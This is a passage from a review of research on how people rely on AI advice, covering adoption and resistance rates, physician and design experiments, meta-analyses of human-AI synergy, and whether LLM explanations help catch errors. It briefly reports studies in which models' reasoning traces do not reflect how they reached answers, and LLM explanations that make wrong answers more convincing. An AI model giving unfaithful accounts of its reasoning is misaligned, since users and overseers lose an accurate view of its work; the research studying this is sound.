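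The two measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree at the start. Many studies instead count overreliance as the share of all wrong advice that ends up as the final answer. In the example, that share is three out of four, or 75%, although the participant had made two of those three mistakes before seeing any advice. But an AI that confirms someone's mistake may stop them from looking further, and the two measures don't capture this effect because they exclude agreement.

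When the answer is a number, such as a price or a risk, people can also move part of the way towards the advice. The most common measure for such tasks, according to *Advice Taking When the Stakes Are High* (2025), is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A doctor who first puts a patient's risk at 10%, sees an estimate of 20% and settles on 14% has given the advice a weight of (14 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. An average weight of 0.5 could mean that every doctor moved halfway towards the advice, or that half ignored it and half adopted it completely. Moving towards a bad estimate also gets the same score as moving towards a good one.

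Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to report. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Sixteen reported final accuracy, 13 overreliance, ten the adoption rate, nine the resistance rate and eight the agreement rate. Researchers also label the same behaviour differently. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is appropriate reliance in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. Two papers that both report less overreliance may therefore have measured different things.

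### Forty-six physicians and a language model

These measures still apply to an LLM when the task has a fixed set of answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts before it answers and cites the passages it used. In this experiment, CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta.

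The 46 physicians, who worked in dermatology in 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 answers. For each question, a physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's choice and the cited passages. The physician judged whether each passage supported that choice before keeping or changing the first answer. The physicians could not rephrase the question or reply to CORA, and they were not told whether they or CORA had been right.

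Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts are enough to reconstruct how each combination turned out, with the first and last rows following by subtraction:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

The adoption rate was 110/171, or 64.3%, and the resistance rate was 31/48, or 64.6%. In over a third of the cases where CORA wrongly contradicted a correct physician, the physician gave up the right answer. Accuracy still rose because physicians had 171 chances to correct a wrong answer by following CORA's advice and only 48 chances to lose a right one that way. They corrected 110 answers and changed 23 from right to wrong, a net gain of 87 correct answers, or 11.8 percentage points. CORA had confirmed the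 physician's original answer in six of those 23 cases, which neither rate counts.

The average hides a decline on the 92 questions that CORA got wrong. Physicians were right on 52% of these before seeing its answer and on 34% afterwards. The counts also imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, so this was augmentation without synergy. The physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer, but their resistance rate would then have been zero. Reliance and decision quality are separate results, and *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticises earlier research for conflating them.

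Physicians' use of the advice depended heavily on whether they thought the cited passages supported it. When CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they judged that at least one passage supported it, and in 34% if they judged that none did. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no supporting passage, but in only 8 of the 23 where they saw one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look verified without proving it.

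That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already convinced by the answer may have judged the passages more generously. The resistance rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 48 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%.

The physicians also saw every question twice, so some might have corrected themselves without help. The reconstructed table is weak evidence against this, because in all 44 cases where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, the physician's final answer was wrong too. But those may have been the hardest questions, and CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged further thought.

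### What a lower error rate changes

The harm from following wrong advice depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a person could answer 1,000 questions correctly alone, but gives up the right answer 35% of the time when a chatbot contradicts it. The person loses 70 right answers (35% of 200) if the chatbot is wrong on 20% of the questions, and seven if it is wrong on 2%.

Rare errors are also harder to study. To estimate that 35% to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 90 wrong answers, assuming the cases are independent. Collecting them would take 450 questions with a chatbot that errs on 20% of questions, and 4,500 with one that errs on 2%. If CORA had been wrong 2% of the time, the physicians' 736 answers would have included only about eight cases from which to calculate the resistance rate.

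Researchers deal with this by choosing cases that the AI gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with advice from a support vector machine, an older kind of predictive model. The model was right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers picked the test cases so that half of its advice was wrong. Among the 100 participants who saw the advice without an explanation, the adoption rate was 29.6% and the resistance rate was 71.9%. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

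Taken at face value, the model made people slightly worse. A short formula shows how much of that comes from the choice of test cases. Let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong, *h* the share of cases a person first gets right, *A* the adoption rate and *R* the resistance rate. If people are equally likely to be right whether or not the AI is, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *e*)(1 − *h*)*A* − *eh*(1 − *R*).

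The first term counts the wrong answers that good advice corrects, and the second counts the right answers that bad advice turns wrong. With *e* = 0.5, the formula gives a loss of 1.2 percentage points, close to the 1.6 that Schemmer and colleagues observed. With the model's real error rate, *e* = 0.14, and the same behaviour, it gives a gain of about nine points. An experiment that makes half the answers wrong is a good way to measure adoption and resistance, but its overall accuracy doesn't show how much the advice would help or harm people in everyday use.

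The two measures can separate effects that accuracy combines. A second group in the same study also saw highlighted words that explained the AI's verdict. Their adoption rate was higher, at 38.9%, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Their resistance rate was about the same, at 69.5%. If the explanations had simply made people more compliant, resistance should have fallen too.

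Putting an everyday error rate into the formula still assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare. They may become less watchful, and the errors may also change. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as models improve, because the output is more convincing.

In the example of 1,000 questions, a person who resisted none of the better chatbot's errors would lose 20 right answers, still far fewer than 70. But this comparison counts all errors as equally serious. If the remaining errors are the most harmful ones, such as missed drug interactions, total harm could fall much less than the number of lost answers does.

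### When the answer is a text or a conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues found that the few studies of reliance on LLMs had mostly asked people to judge whether factual statements were true or false, a task for which the old measures still work. They argue that these measures fail in ordinary use because conversations run for several turns, answers are complex, and standards of success vary with the task.

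With a complex text, it is often unclear what counts as acceptance. A person can agree with a chatbot's argument and reject its recommendation, or append its text to their own correct answer. The first remedy that Ibrahim and colleagues propose is to measure reliance in finer detail, for instance by how much of the AI's text survives in the final version. One such measure is the *normalised edit distance*, which can be calculated in words:

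edit distance = words inserted, deleted or replaced / words in the longer version.

Suppose a chatbot drafts a 100-word invitation to a meeting on Thursday but writes "Tuesday". One user corrects the day and sends the rest unchanged, which gives an edit distance of 0.01. Another replaces 40 words to make the tone warmer but leaves the wrong day, which gives a distance of 0.40. By this measure the second user relied on the draft much less, but only the second user accepted its mistake. A score for similarity of meaning would have a similar weakness, since one wrong day barely changes what an invitation is about.

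Edit distance therefore measures how much text people adopt, but not whether they should have adopted it. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording which components of an answer people accept, and running controlled studies with planted errors. For the invitation, a researcher could combine the two by planting the wrong day and checking whether people leave it in. This again distinguishes accepting right advice from accepting wrong advice, one claim at a time. It can't cover faults that nobody planted, or weaknesses that no single sentence contains, such as an argument that leaves out the main objection.

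The adoption and resistance rates also both need a first answer that the AI has not influenced, which a conversation may not provide. Someone deciding whether to change jobs may begin by asking a chatbot what to consider. By the time they state a preference, the reply may already have led them to think mostly about salary. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking adoption turn by turn and checking whether early suggestions anchor later decisions.

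Researchers can also record a person's view before and after the conversation. That would measure the total change but not show which reply caused it. The chatbot may also have changed its advice when the user objected, in which case there is no single advice value to use in calculating the weight of advice.

Scores for separate replies can also fail to show whether a conversation helped the user. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (Ding and Tan, 2026) gives an invented example of a beginner whose program plays no sound. Two assistants correctly suggest that a variable name may be inconsistent. When the beginner says they don't understand, one restates the principle, while the other explains which line to find and what to compare it with. An evaluator who checked only for correctness could give both the same score.

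For tasks with no agreed answer, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome. Relying on the LLM would be appropriate if the user got the result they wanted, and overreliance if they didn't. Underreliance would mean that the user failed without the LLM but would have succeeded by relying on it. For personal advice, researchers might have to wait days or weeks to see the result.

This makes it possible to study uses that the older definitions exclude, but it also changes what overreliance means. An applicant would count as having overrelied if they sent an excellent cover letter written by a chatbot and lost the job to a stronger candidate, and as having relied appropriately if they sent a poor one and got the job anyway. Researchers can still learn from outcomes over many people if they randomly assign some of them to work without the chatbot, but the outcome of a single decision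 is weak evidence of whether the person was right to rely on it.

Their third remedy is to collect more evidence, such as whether people open the cited sources, ask follow-up questions or feel more confident afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people who rely heavily and rarely check may be overrelying even when the usual measures look fine, because they might have been lucky. But skipping a check can be sensible when the system is rarely wrong and little is at stake.

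### What users question in real conversations

Checking is one of the few such signs that appear in ordinary chat logs. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, taken from 98,007 English conversations in two collections. ShareChat holds conversations that users shared publicly between 2023 and 2025, of which the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to have them collected.

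An LLM, Qwen3-30B-A3B, labelled each user message. *Checking* meant asking for confirmation ("Are you sure?"), a source or the grounds for a claim. *Challenging* meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. *Accepting* meant carrying on without visibly doing either. About a quarter of the pairs fitted none of these labels, often because the answer made no checkable claim. Among the remaining 368,644, users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time.

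The wording of an answer was a weak predictor of whether the user would question it. When an answer was hedged, the odds that the user would check it rather than accept it were about 1.10 times as high, and the odds of a challenge were about 1.04 times as high. Biswas and Lin also tried to predict the user's reaction from features of the answer such as links, hedges and disclaimers. These predictions scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, the type of request and the point reached in the conversation scored 0.59.

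Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned at least 71% of the answers. Conversations that began with technical help were overrepresented in this group, and those that began with writing were underrepresented. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but most of this gap arose because some conversations had more questioning overall.

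Users often had little to inspect. Answers referred to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the relevant pairs, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The 31.9% figure is probably too high, since a small audit found that about a third of the detected cases were false alarms. The collections may also have lost some links that users saw on screen.

The logs do not record which answers were right, so the 28.7% is not a rate of appropriate reliance. The study counts a user who questions a correct answer the same as one who questions a false one. "Accepting" also includes people who looked the claim up elsewhere and then continued the conversation. The study had to leave out answers with no reply, including the last answer in a conversation, which may be the one the person acted on. The conversations were also publicly shared, so they are probably not typical.

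The labels are also uncertain. In a sample, one human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging labels, but nobody measured how many questions and objections the model had missed. The logs are better evidence of where users openly express doubt than of how well users judge answers.

### Experiments in which every participant gets a different answer

Laboratory studies can establish which answers are right, but a live generative system may give each participant a different output. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed four studies they ran between January 2024 and September 2025. Two tested GPT-4o voice assistants for cars. The other two tested image tools for designers, one a paper prototype and the other a working program that used several models, including DALL·E 3.

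It was hard to tell whether the interface, the participant's request or the model had caused a bad session. In one of the car studies, participants filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. Interviews then showed that delays and the model's invented answers had often influenced the scores. In the study of the working image tool, some participants blamed odd pictures on their own "bad writing".

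Their advice covers each stage of a study:

- **Before the sessions,** ask participants about their experience with similar tools, give them a warm-up that resembles the real task, and prepare saved outputs in case the system fails.
- **During the sessions,** use hidden instructions to narrow the model's output when the task has a definite goal, and loosen them when participants are meant to explore. Let people retry a failed request, but set a limit.
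- **For the analysis,** log every prompt, output and delay, label the system's failures, and ask participants what they had expected it to do.

This advice is sensible and comes from experience, but that experience is limited to the researchers' own four studies, and they did not test whether following the advice makes results more reliable. It also concerns usability more than reliance. Park and colleagues suggest separating sessions with invented answers from those without, which needs particular care in a study of reliance. Separating them helps explain a low usability score, but the two groups are no longer random, because participants' own prompts affect how many invented answers they receive.

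A study of reliance could deal with this by using two groups. One would receive saved answers with the same planted errors, so researchers could measure how often people accept a mistake. The other would use the live system, so researchers could measure how often people's own prompts produce a mistake. The study would need both groups because the everyday harm from overreliance depends on both rates.

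## Do people perform with generative AI as earlier studies would predict?

AI help produced augmentation without synergy both for the physicians who used CORA and for the people who judged hotel reviews with a predictive model. Two experiments can't show whether this is the usual outcome or whether generative AI has changed it. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give a better idea. One team has published two, the first mostly on predictive AI and the second only on generative AI.

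### A common scale for different experiments

One experiment may count correctly identified birds, while another times programmers. To pool such results, both meta-analyses use *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

*g* = (average with AI − average of the comparison) / standard deviation.

*g* also includes a correction for small samples. Suppose people average 60 points on a test without AI and 65 with it, and the standard deviation is 10. Then *g* is about 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 69% of people without it. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

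Synergy is how well the human–AI combination did relative to people alone or AI alone, whichever did better on average in that experiment, so a negative score means the combination did worse.

The scale doesn't show how much people gained in ordinary units. The same five-point gain would give a *g* of 1 if the standard deviation were 5.

### The earlier result: help without synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. They found 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions or measures. Of these, 336 came from tasks in which people chose among options or gave a number, the kind of task predictive AI is built for. The other 34 came from creation tasks, in which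 people produced something open-ended, such as a text.

Augmentation averaged 0.64 and synergy −0.23. AI usually helped people, but on the researchers' chosen measures, giving the task to whichever of the two performed better alone would have produced better results on average. The effects varied widely. According to the supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), 140 of the 315 effects for decision tasks scored by accuracy (44%) were positive.

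Two tasks from one of the pooled papers show how synergy can appear or fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, used the same design and the same AI accuracy for both:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was simulated, and the researchers told participants it was 90% accurate. Each participant saw 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases but only three of the ten difficult ones, which were of two kinds. For birds, the difficult kinds were two similar wrens and two similar woodpeckers. On the difficult cases, one group also saw a warning about how often the AI got them wrong. Both combined scores in the table appear to come from this group.

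People could tell the woodpeckers apart fairly well without help. Those who saw the AI's answer with no warning did significantly worse on the woodpeckers than people with no AI, and the warning prevented this drop. The warned group could therefore benefit from the AI on ordinary birds and still rely on their own judgment for the woodpeckers.

On the hotel reviews, the warning did not detectably change people's accuracy on the difficult cases. People had little skill of their own at this task, where guessing would have scored 50%. They could still have used the warning by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer, which is right 80% of the time when there are two options and the AI is right 20% of the time. Their scores suggest that few did. Each group had only about 25 people, so the percentages are imprecise.

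Across all the experiments, synergy averaged 0.46 when people alone did better than the AI alone, and −0.54 when the AI did better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This explanation fits the bird and hotel results, but the researchers did not test it.

### Why a better AI makes synergy harder

Simple arithmetic offers a second explanation, which doesn't require anyone's judgement to be worse. Take a person who is right 70% of the time alone and whose adoption and resistance rates are both 65%, close to those of the physicians who used CORA. With the symbols used earlier for the AI's error rate (*e*), the person's unaided accuracy (*h*), adoption (*A*) and resistance (*R*), the difference from the AI alone is

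combined accuracy − AI accuracy = *ehR* − (1 − *e*)(1 − *h*)(1 − *A*).

The first term counts the AI's errors that the person avoids. The second counts the correct advice that the person rejects in favour of a wrong answer. As before, the formula assumes that people are equally likely to be right whether the AI is right or wrong, and that they keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

If the AI is right 80% of the time, the pair reaches about 81%, a slight synergy. If the AI improves to 98% and the person's habits stay the same, the pair reaches about 89%. The person now gains 19 points from the AI instead of 11, but the pair scores nine points below the AI instead of one point above it. This happens because the person has few AI errors left to catch and many more chances to reject a correct answer.

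Better models should therefore increase augmentation and reduce synergy on such tasks, unless people also learn to defer more often. The formula does not cover tasks that people and AI divide between them, or tasks where a person supplies information the AI lacks.

### The same averages with generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October 2026 for generative AI. They included 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. This time, a paper had to measure people with and without AI but did not have to test the AI alone. The synergy result therefore rests on less than a tenth of the data:

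| | 2024, mostly predictive AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

The new averages are roughly what one would have predicted from the old ones. The intervals overlap in both rows, so the figures are poor evidence that generative AI helps people less or that people now fall further behind it. Without the eight outliers among the 54 experiments, the synergy estimate shrinks to −0.20 but remains clearly negative, so its direction is better established than its size.

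However, a similar average doesn't show that the same thing is happening in both sets of experiments. Nobody gave comparable people the same task with a predictive system and a generative one. The tasks, participants and models all differ, and these differences could have cancelled out. For instance, stronger models could have raised augmentation while harder tasks lowered it. In both meta-analyses, over 90% of the variation between effect sizes came from something other than sampling error. The averages are therefore a poor guide to what will happen in any particular workplace.

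The experiments that tested the AI alone may also be unusual. A researcher can easily give a chatbot an exam question and record its answer, but it is harder to define "AI alone" when a user has to explain a vague goal over twenty messages. If researchers tend to test the AI alone on tasks it can finish unaided, they are also choosing tasks on which it is likely to beat a person, making synergy difficult.

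The estimates of augmentation may be somewhat too high in both periods, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard correction for missing studies did not change the 2026 estimate, though Vaccaro and colleagues say this doesn't settle whether it is too high.

Requiring peer review also makes the results lag behind the technology. One medical trial with GPT-4, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), began enrolling doctors in December 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2026. An analysis dated October 2026 therefore does not test the models people were using that month.

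AI agents also did most of the work that researchers had done by hand for the earlier analysis. Models from OpenAI screened 15,495 records, selected 2,403 for closer reading and extracted the numbers from the 420 papers that qualified. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, checked separate samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

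Finding no errors in 30 papers is reassuring, but there could still be errors in up to about 10% of all the papers. Scattered mistakes would be unlikely to reproduce the main pattern of the 2024 analysis by chance. The agents' coding of each experiment's features, such as whether people and AI had separate subtasks, is less certain because it can require interpretation.

### Which conditions made a difference

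Both meta-analyses looked for *moderators*, features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects. In both, AI helped people more when it was better than they were alone, as one would expect. The two may disagree about cases where people were better than the AI. In the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations outperformed both parties in those cases. In the 2026 one, combinations beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were. When people are stronger, beating them means beating both parties, which is synergy, so this result casts some doubt on whether the earlier advantage recurs with generative AI. The question remains open because the 2026 paper's written results give no synergy figure for this case.

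People and a generative system can do better together than either does alone when the people are stronger than the system. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) cites a coding benchmark on which an AI agent alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%. An agent that fails almost every task is an extreme case. The benchmark also reports only overall pass rates, so it doesn't show which tasks the agent helped with. The same paper found the more familiar pattern in six clinical settings, where clinicians with a model's prediction did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone.

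The most hopeful result in the 2024 analysis was for creation tasks, where synergy averaged 0.19, compared with −0.27 for decisions. The difference was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues reasoned that creative work often combines an idea, which a person might supply, with routine filling-in that AI can do. But the analysis included only 34 effects for creation, and the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so it did not firmly establish synergy in these tasks.

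The 2026 analysis was a chance to test the 2024 suggestion, since people mostly use generative AI to create things, but its written results don't include a synergy figure for creation tasks. In that analysis, people and AI each working alone performed about equally well on creation tasks, while AI was clearly better at decisions. Two equally good partners with different strengths have more to gain from working together than a weak one and a strong one do. The suggestion that they achieve synergy in creation tasks is therefore plausible, but it remains unconfirmed.

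Dividing the work between people and AI looks promising in both analyses, though the older one had very little evidence on it. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance. In one of them, by Hemmer and colleagues, a model classified the images it was more confident about and passed the rest to a person. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, by Lai and colleagues, an AI wrote summaries and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's own summaries and 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

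In the 2026 analysis, experiments with a division of labour had greater augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and higher synergy scores (*p* = 0.031). A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. With 12 independent tests of features that have no effect, the chance that at least one gives a *p*-value below 0.05 is 46%. A higher synergy score can also be negative, which would mean a smaller loss rather than a gain.

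The two analyses differ most clearly on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference to augmentation or synergy, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers give them less attention. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with greater augmentation (*p* = 0.002). This might mean that explanations written by generative AI are more useful, or only that they made people more compliant, and augmentation scores can't distinguish between these possibilities.

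The earlier null result may also have averaged over opposite effects. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) checked whether participants in the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis were told the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included such feedback. Synergy averaged −0.31 when participants received explanations without feedback and 0.30 when they received both, although the interval for the second estimate ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues argue that people need feedback to learn when the AI and its explanations are reliable.

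This is a reasonable explanation, and it fits a weakness of the standard experiment, in which people often judge about 30 cases without learning how they did. But the result for explanations with feedback comes from just 24 effect sizes, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random. Researchers who provide feedback may also design easier tasks or recruit more motivated people.

### Experiments that vary who leads

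Moderator analyses compare experiments that differ in many ways at once. To isolate the effect of how people and AI share the work, researchers have to vary it within one experiment. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, did this with 486 people in the UK, who had to invent new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. All the groups with AI used the same model, GPT-4.1, but in different ways:

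- **Model-led.** Participants wrote an idea of up to ten words, and the model developed it into a full proposal that they could edit.
- **Questions.** The model offered three alternatives based on analogies from other fields. Participants chose one, and the model then asked questions to help them develop it.
- **Suggestions.** The model offered alternative ideas and ways to elaborate them, but participants did the rewriting.
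- **Plain chat.** Participants could use the model however they liked.

A fifth group worked without AI. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas, which averaged 2.68 without AI, 2.70 with plain chat, 2.78 with suggestions, 2.96 with questions and 3.11 when the model led. Only the last two were significantly better than working without AI, by 0.36 and 0.55 standard deviations. The same model produced anything from no measurable improvement to a medium-sized one, depending on how people worked with it. Differences in interaction design could therefore explain some of the large variation in the meta-analyses.

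Letting the model lead had drawbacks that don't show up in quality scores for individual ideas. Ideas were more alike when the model led than when it asked questions, which matters to a company that wants a range of options. Participants also felt more ownership of their ideas when the model asked questions (5.71 on a seven-point scale) than when it led (5.03). In a sample of 20 model-led conversations, 90% of participants accepted the model's version without developing it further.

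A second experiment asked 640 people to suggest products that students might buy for under £40. Unlike in the first experiment, every group had the same word limit for the first idea. Questions and model-led rewriting again improved quality, by about half a standard deviation each, and plain chat again did not. But when students rated how likely they were to buy the products, model-led ideas averaged 2.24, slightly below the 2.34 for ideas developed without AI. Ideas from the question group averaged 2.51. Quality ratings are therefore an uncertain guide to an idea's commercial value.

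Maier and colleagues conclude that people should keep the creative lead while the model prompts them to think. Their results support this when variety and ownership matter, but less clearly when the only goal is one good idea. They did not test the model alone, so the experiments measure augmentation but can't show synergy. GPT-4.1 might have scored higher than every group if it had also produced the initial ideas.

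Everett and colleagues did test the AI alone, in a study that varied whether it or the doctor went first. An earlier trial, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), had found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. Everett and colleagues therefore gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its assessment with the doctor's and point out disagreements.

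Doctors who gave their own opinion first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% after. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The order made no significant difference to the overall score, though doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored highest, at 90% according to the paper's summary and 87% according to its results. Neither group's score differed significantly from the AI's, but the AI's came from only 30 responses. The trial is good evidence of augmentation but shows no sign of synergy.

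In the same study, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that they influenced its analysis anyway. Researchers have long known that people anchor on an AI's advice. The reverse could not happen with a predictive model that received only the case, because its advice did not depend on what the doctor thought. With an LLM, asking the doctor to answer first protects the doctor's independence but can make the second opinion less independent if the LLM sees the doctor's answer.

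## Do explanations help people catch errors when the system writes them itself?

A doctor who asks GPT-4 for a diagnosis usually gets reasons with it, even without asking for them. In experiments with predictive AI, explanations tended to make people accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Explanations helped people catch mistakes mainly when they made the mistakes easy to see. An LLM writes its own explanations, fluently and on almost any subject, which could make its mistakes easier to spot or easier to believe.

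Explaining a prediction is a different task from explaining an answer. A model might use eleven facts about an applicant to predict whether a loan is safe. Software can calculate how much each fact raised or lowered the prediction, or find the smallest change to the application that would reverse it. These are claims about the model that anyone with access to it can test. If the software finds that a credit history would have reversed a refusal, a tester can add one and run the model again.

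An LLM usually explains an answer by making claims about the world. For example, a chatbot asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil may answer no and give the population figures. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such an explanation describes why an answer is correct, but not necessarily why the model gave it.

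Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what produced the output. A model's reasoning trace may not be faithful, even though the model writes it before the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites studies in which models did not follow their own traces, and others in which models reached correct answers through traces that had no clear meaning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also appear to show users summaries of the traces rather than the traces themselves.

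An explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer can still help people check that answer, as long as it exposes any errors. A valid proof, for example, is equally useful however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict what the system will do next, such as a bank that needs to know whether its loan model will treat similar applicants badly.

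Some older experiments had already used explanations that, like a chatbot's, give reasons for an answer without describing the model. The study by Bansal and colleagues, for example, used written arguments of this kind for law-school questions.

### Reasons make wrong answers more convincing too

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in June 2024. Each person answered three factual or mathematical questions while thinking aloud, and could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people's final answers agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and people agreed with it in nine of those. They were about as confident when they followed a wrong answer (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as when they followed a right one (5.97).

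The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong, and had people try the same questions again. People gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that asking for more explanation is not a reliable way to find a mistake.

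For the main experiment, 308 US adults answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. They had help from "Theta", a fictional LLM whose replies the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity. Each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones. One of each came with nothing added, one with an explanation, one with three links to sources, and one with both. Participants could open the links but not search the web themselves, and nobody told them which answers had been right. They agreed with Theta at these rates:

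| Added to the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

An explanation without sources raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. It also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, from 65% with the answer alone to 28%. Participants who saw explanations rated how well Theta had justified its answer at 5.51 out of 7 when it was wrong and 5.52 when it was right.

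In the top row of the table, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more likely. As a result, scores were low in every condition. Averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers, participants scored 44.5% with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both. Guessing would have scored 50%.

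The ranking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If Theta had been wrong 10% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have scored 72% with explanations and 69% with sources, but accepting every answer would have scored 90%. People would have scored the same with either display if about a quarter of the answers had been wrong.

The wrong explanations may also have been unusually smooth, because the researchers asked GPT-4o why the wrong answer was correct. They found these explanations similar to those it wrote when simply asked the question, but a model told to defend a mistake might still write a smoother explanation than one that made the mistake itself.

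### What sources and contradictions add

Sources had a different effect from explanations. Without an explanation, sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by about six. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant. When Theta also gave an explanation, most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers disappeared.

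One possible reason is that people opened the links and found the mistake, as some did. In the think-aloud study, one participant had to work out how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles with each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until they saw the error from a source. In 11 cases across both rounds, people answered correctly although ChatGPT was wrong, and they had checked sources in seven of those.

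In the larger experiment, however, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. On questions that Theta got wrong, people who opened at least one link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, so the links may not explain the whole gap. Even 37% is low, given that the researchers found the sources relevant and mostly accurate.

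People who didn't open the links still did slightly better than the 19.5% scored when Theta gave no sources, though that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the links affected even people who didn't open them, so checking the sources can't fully explain why the links helped.

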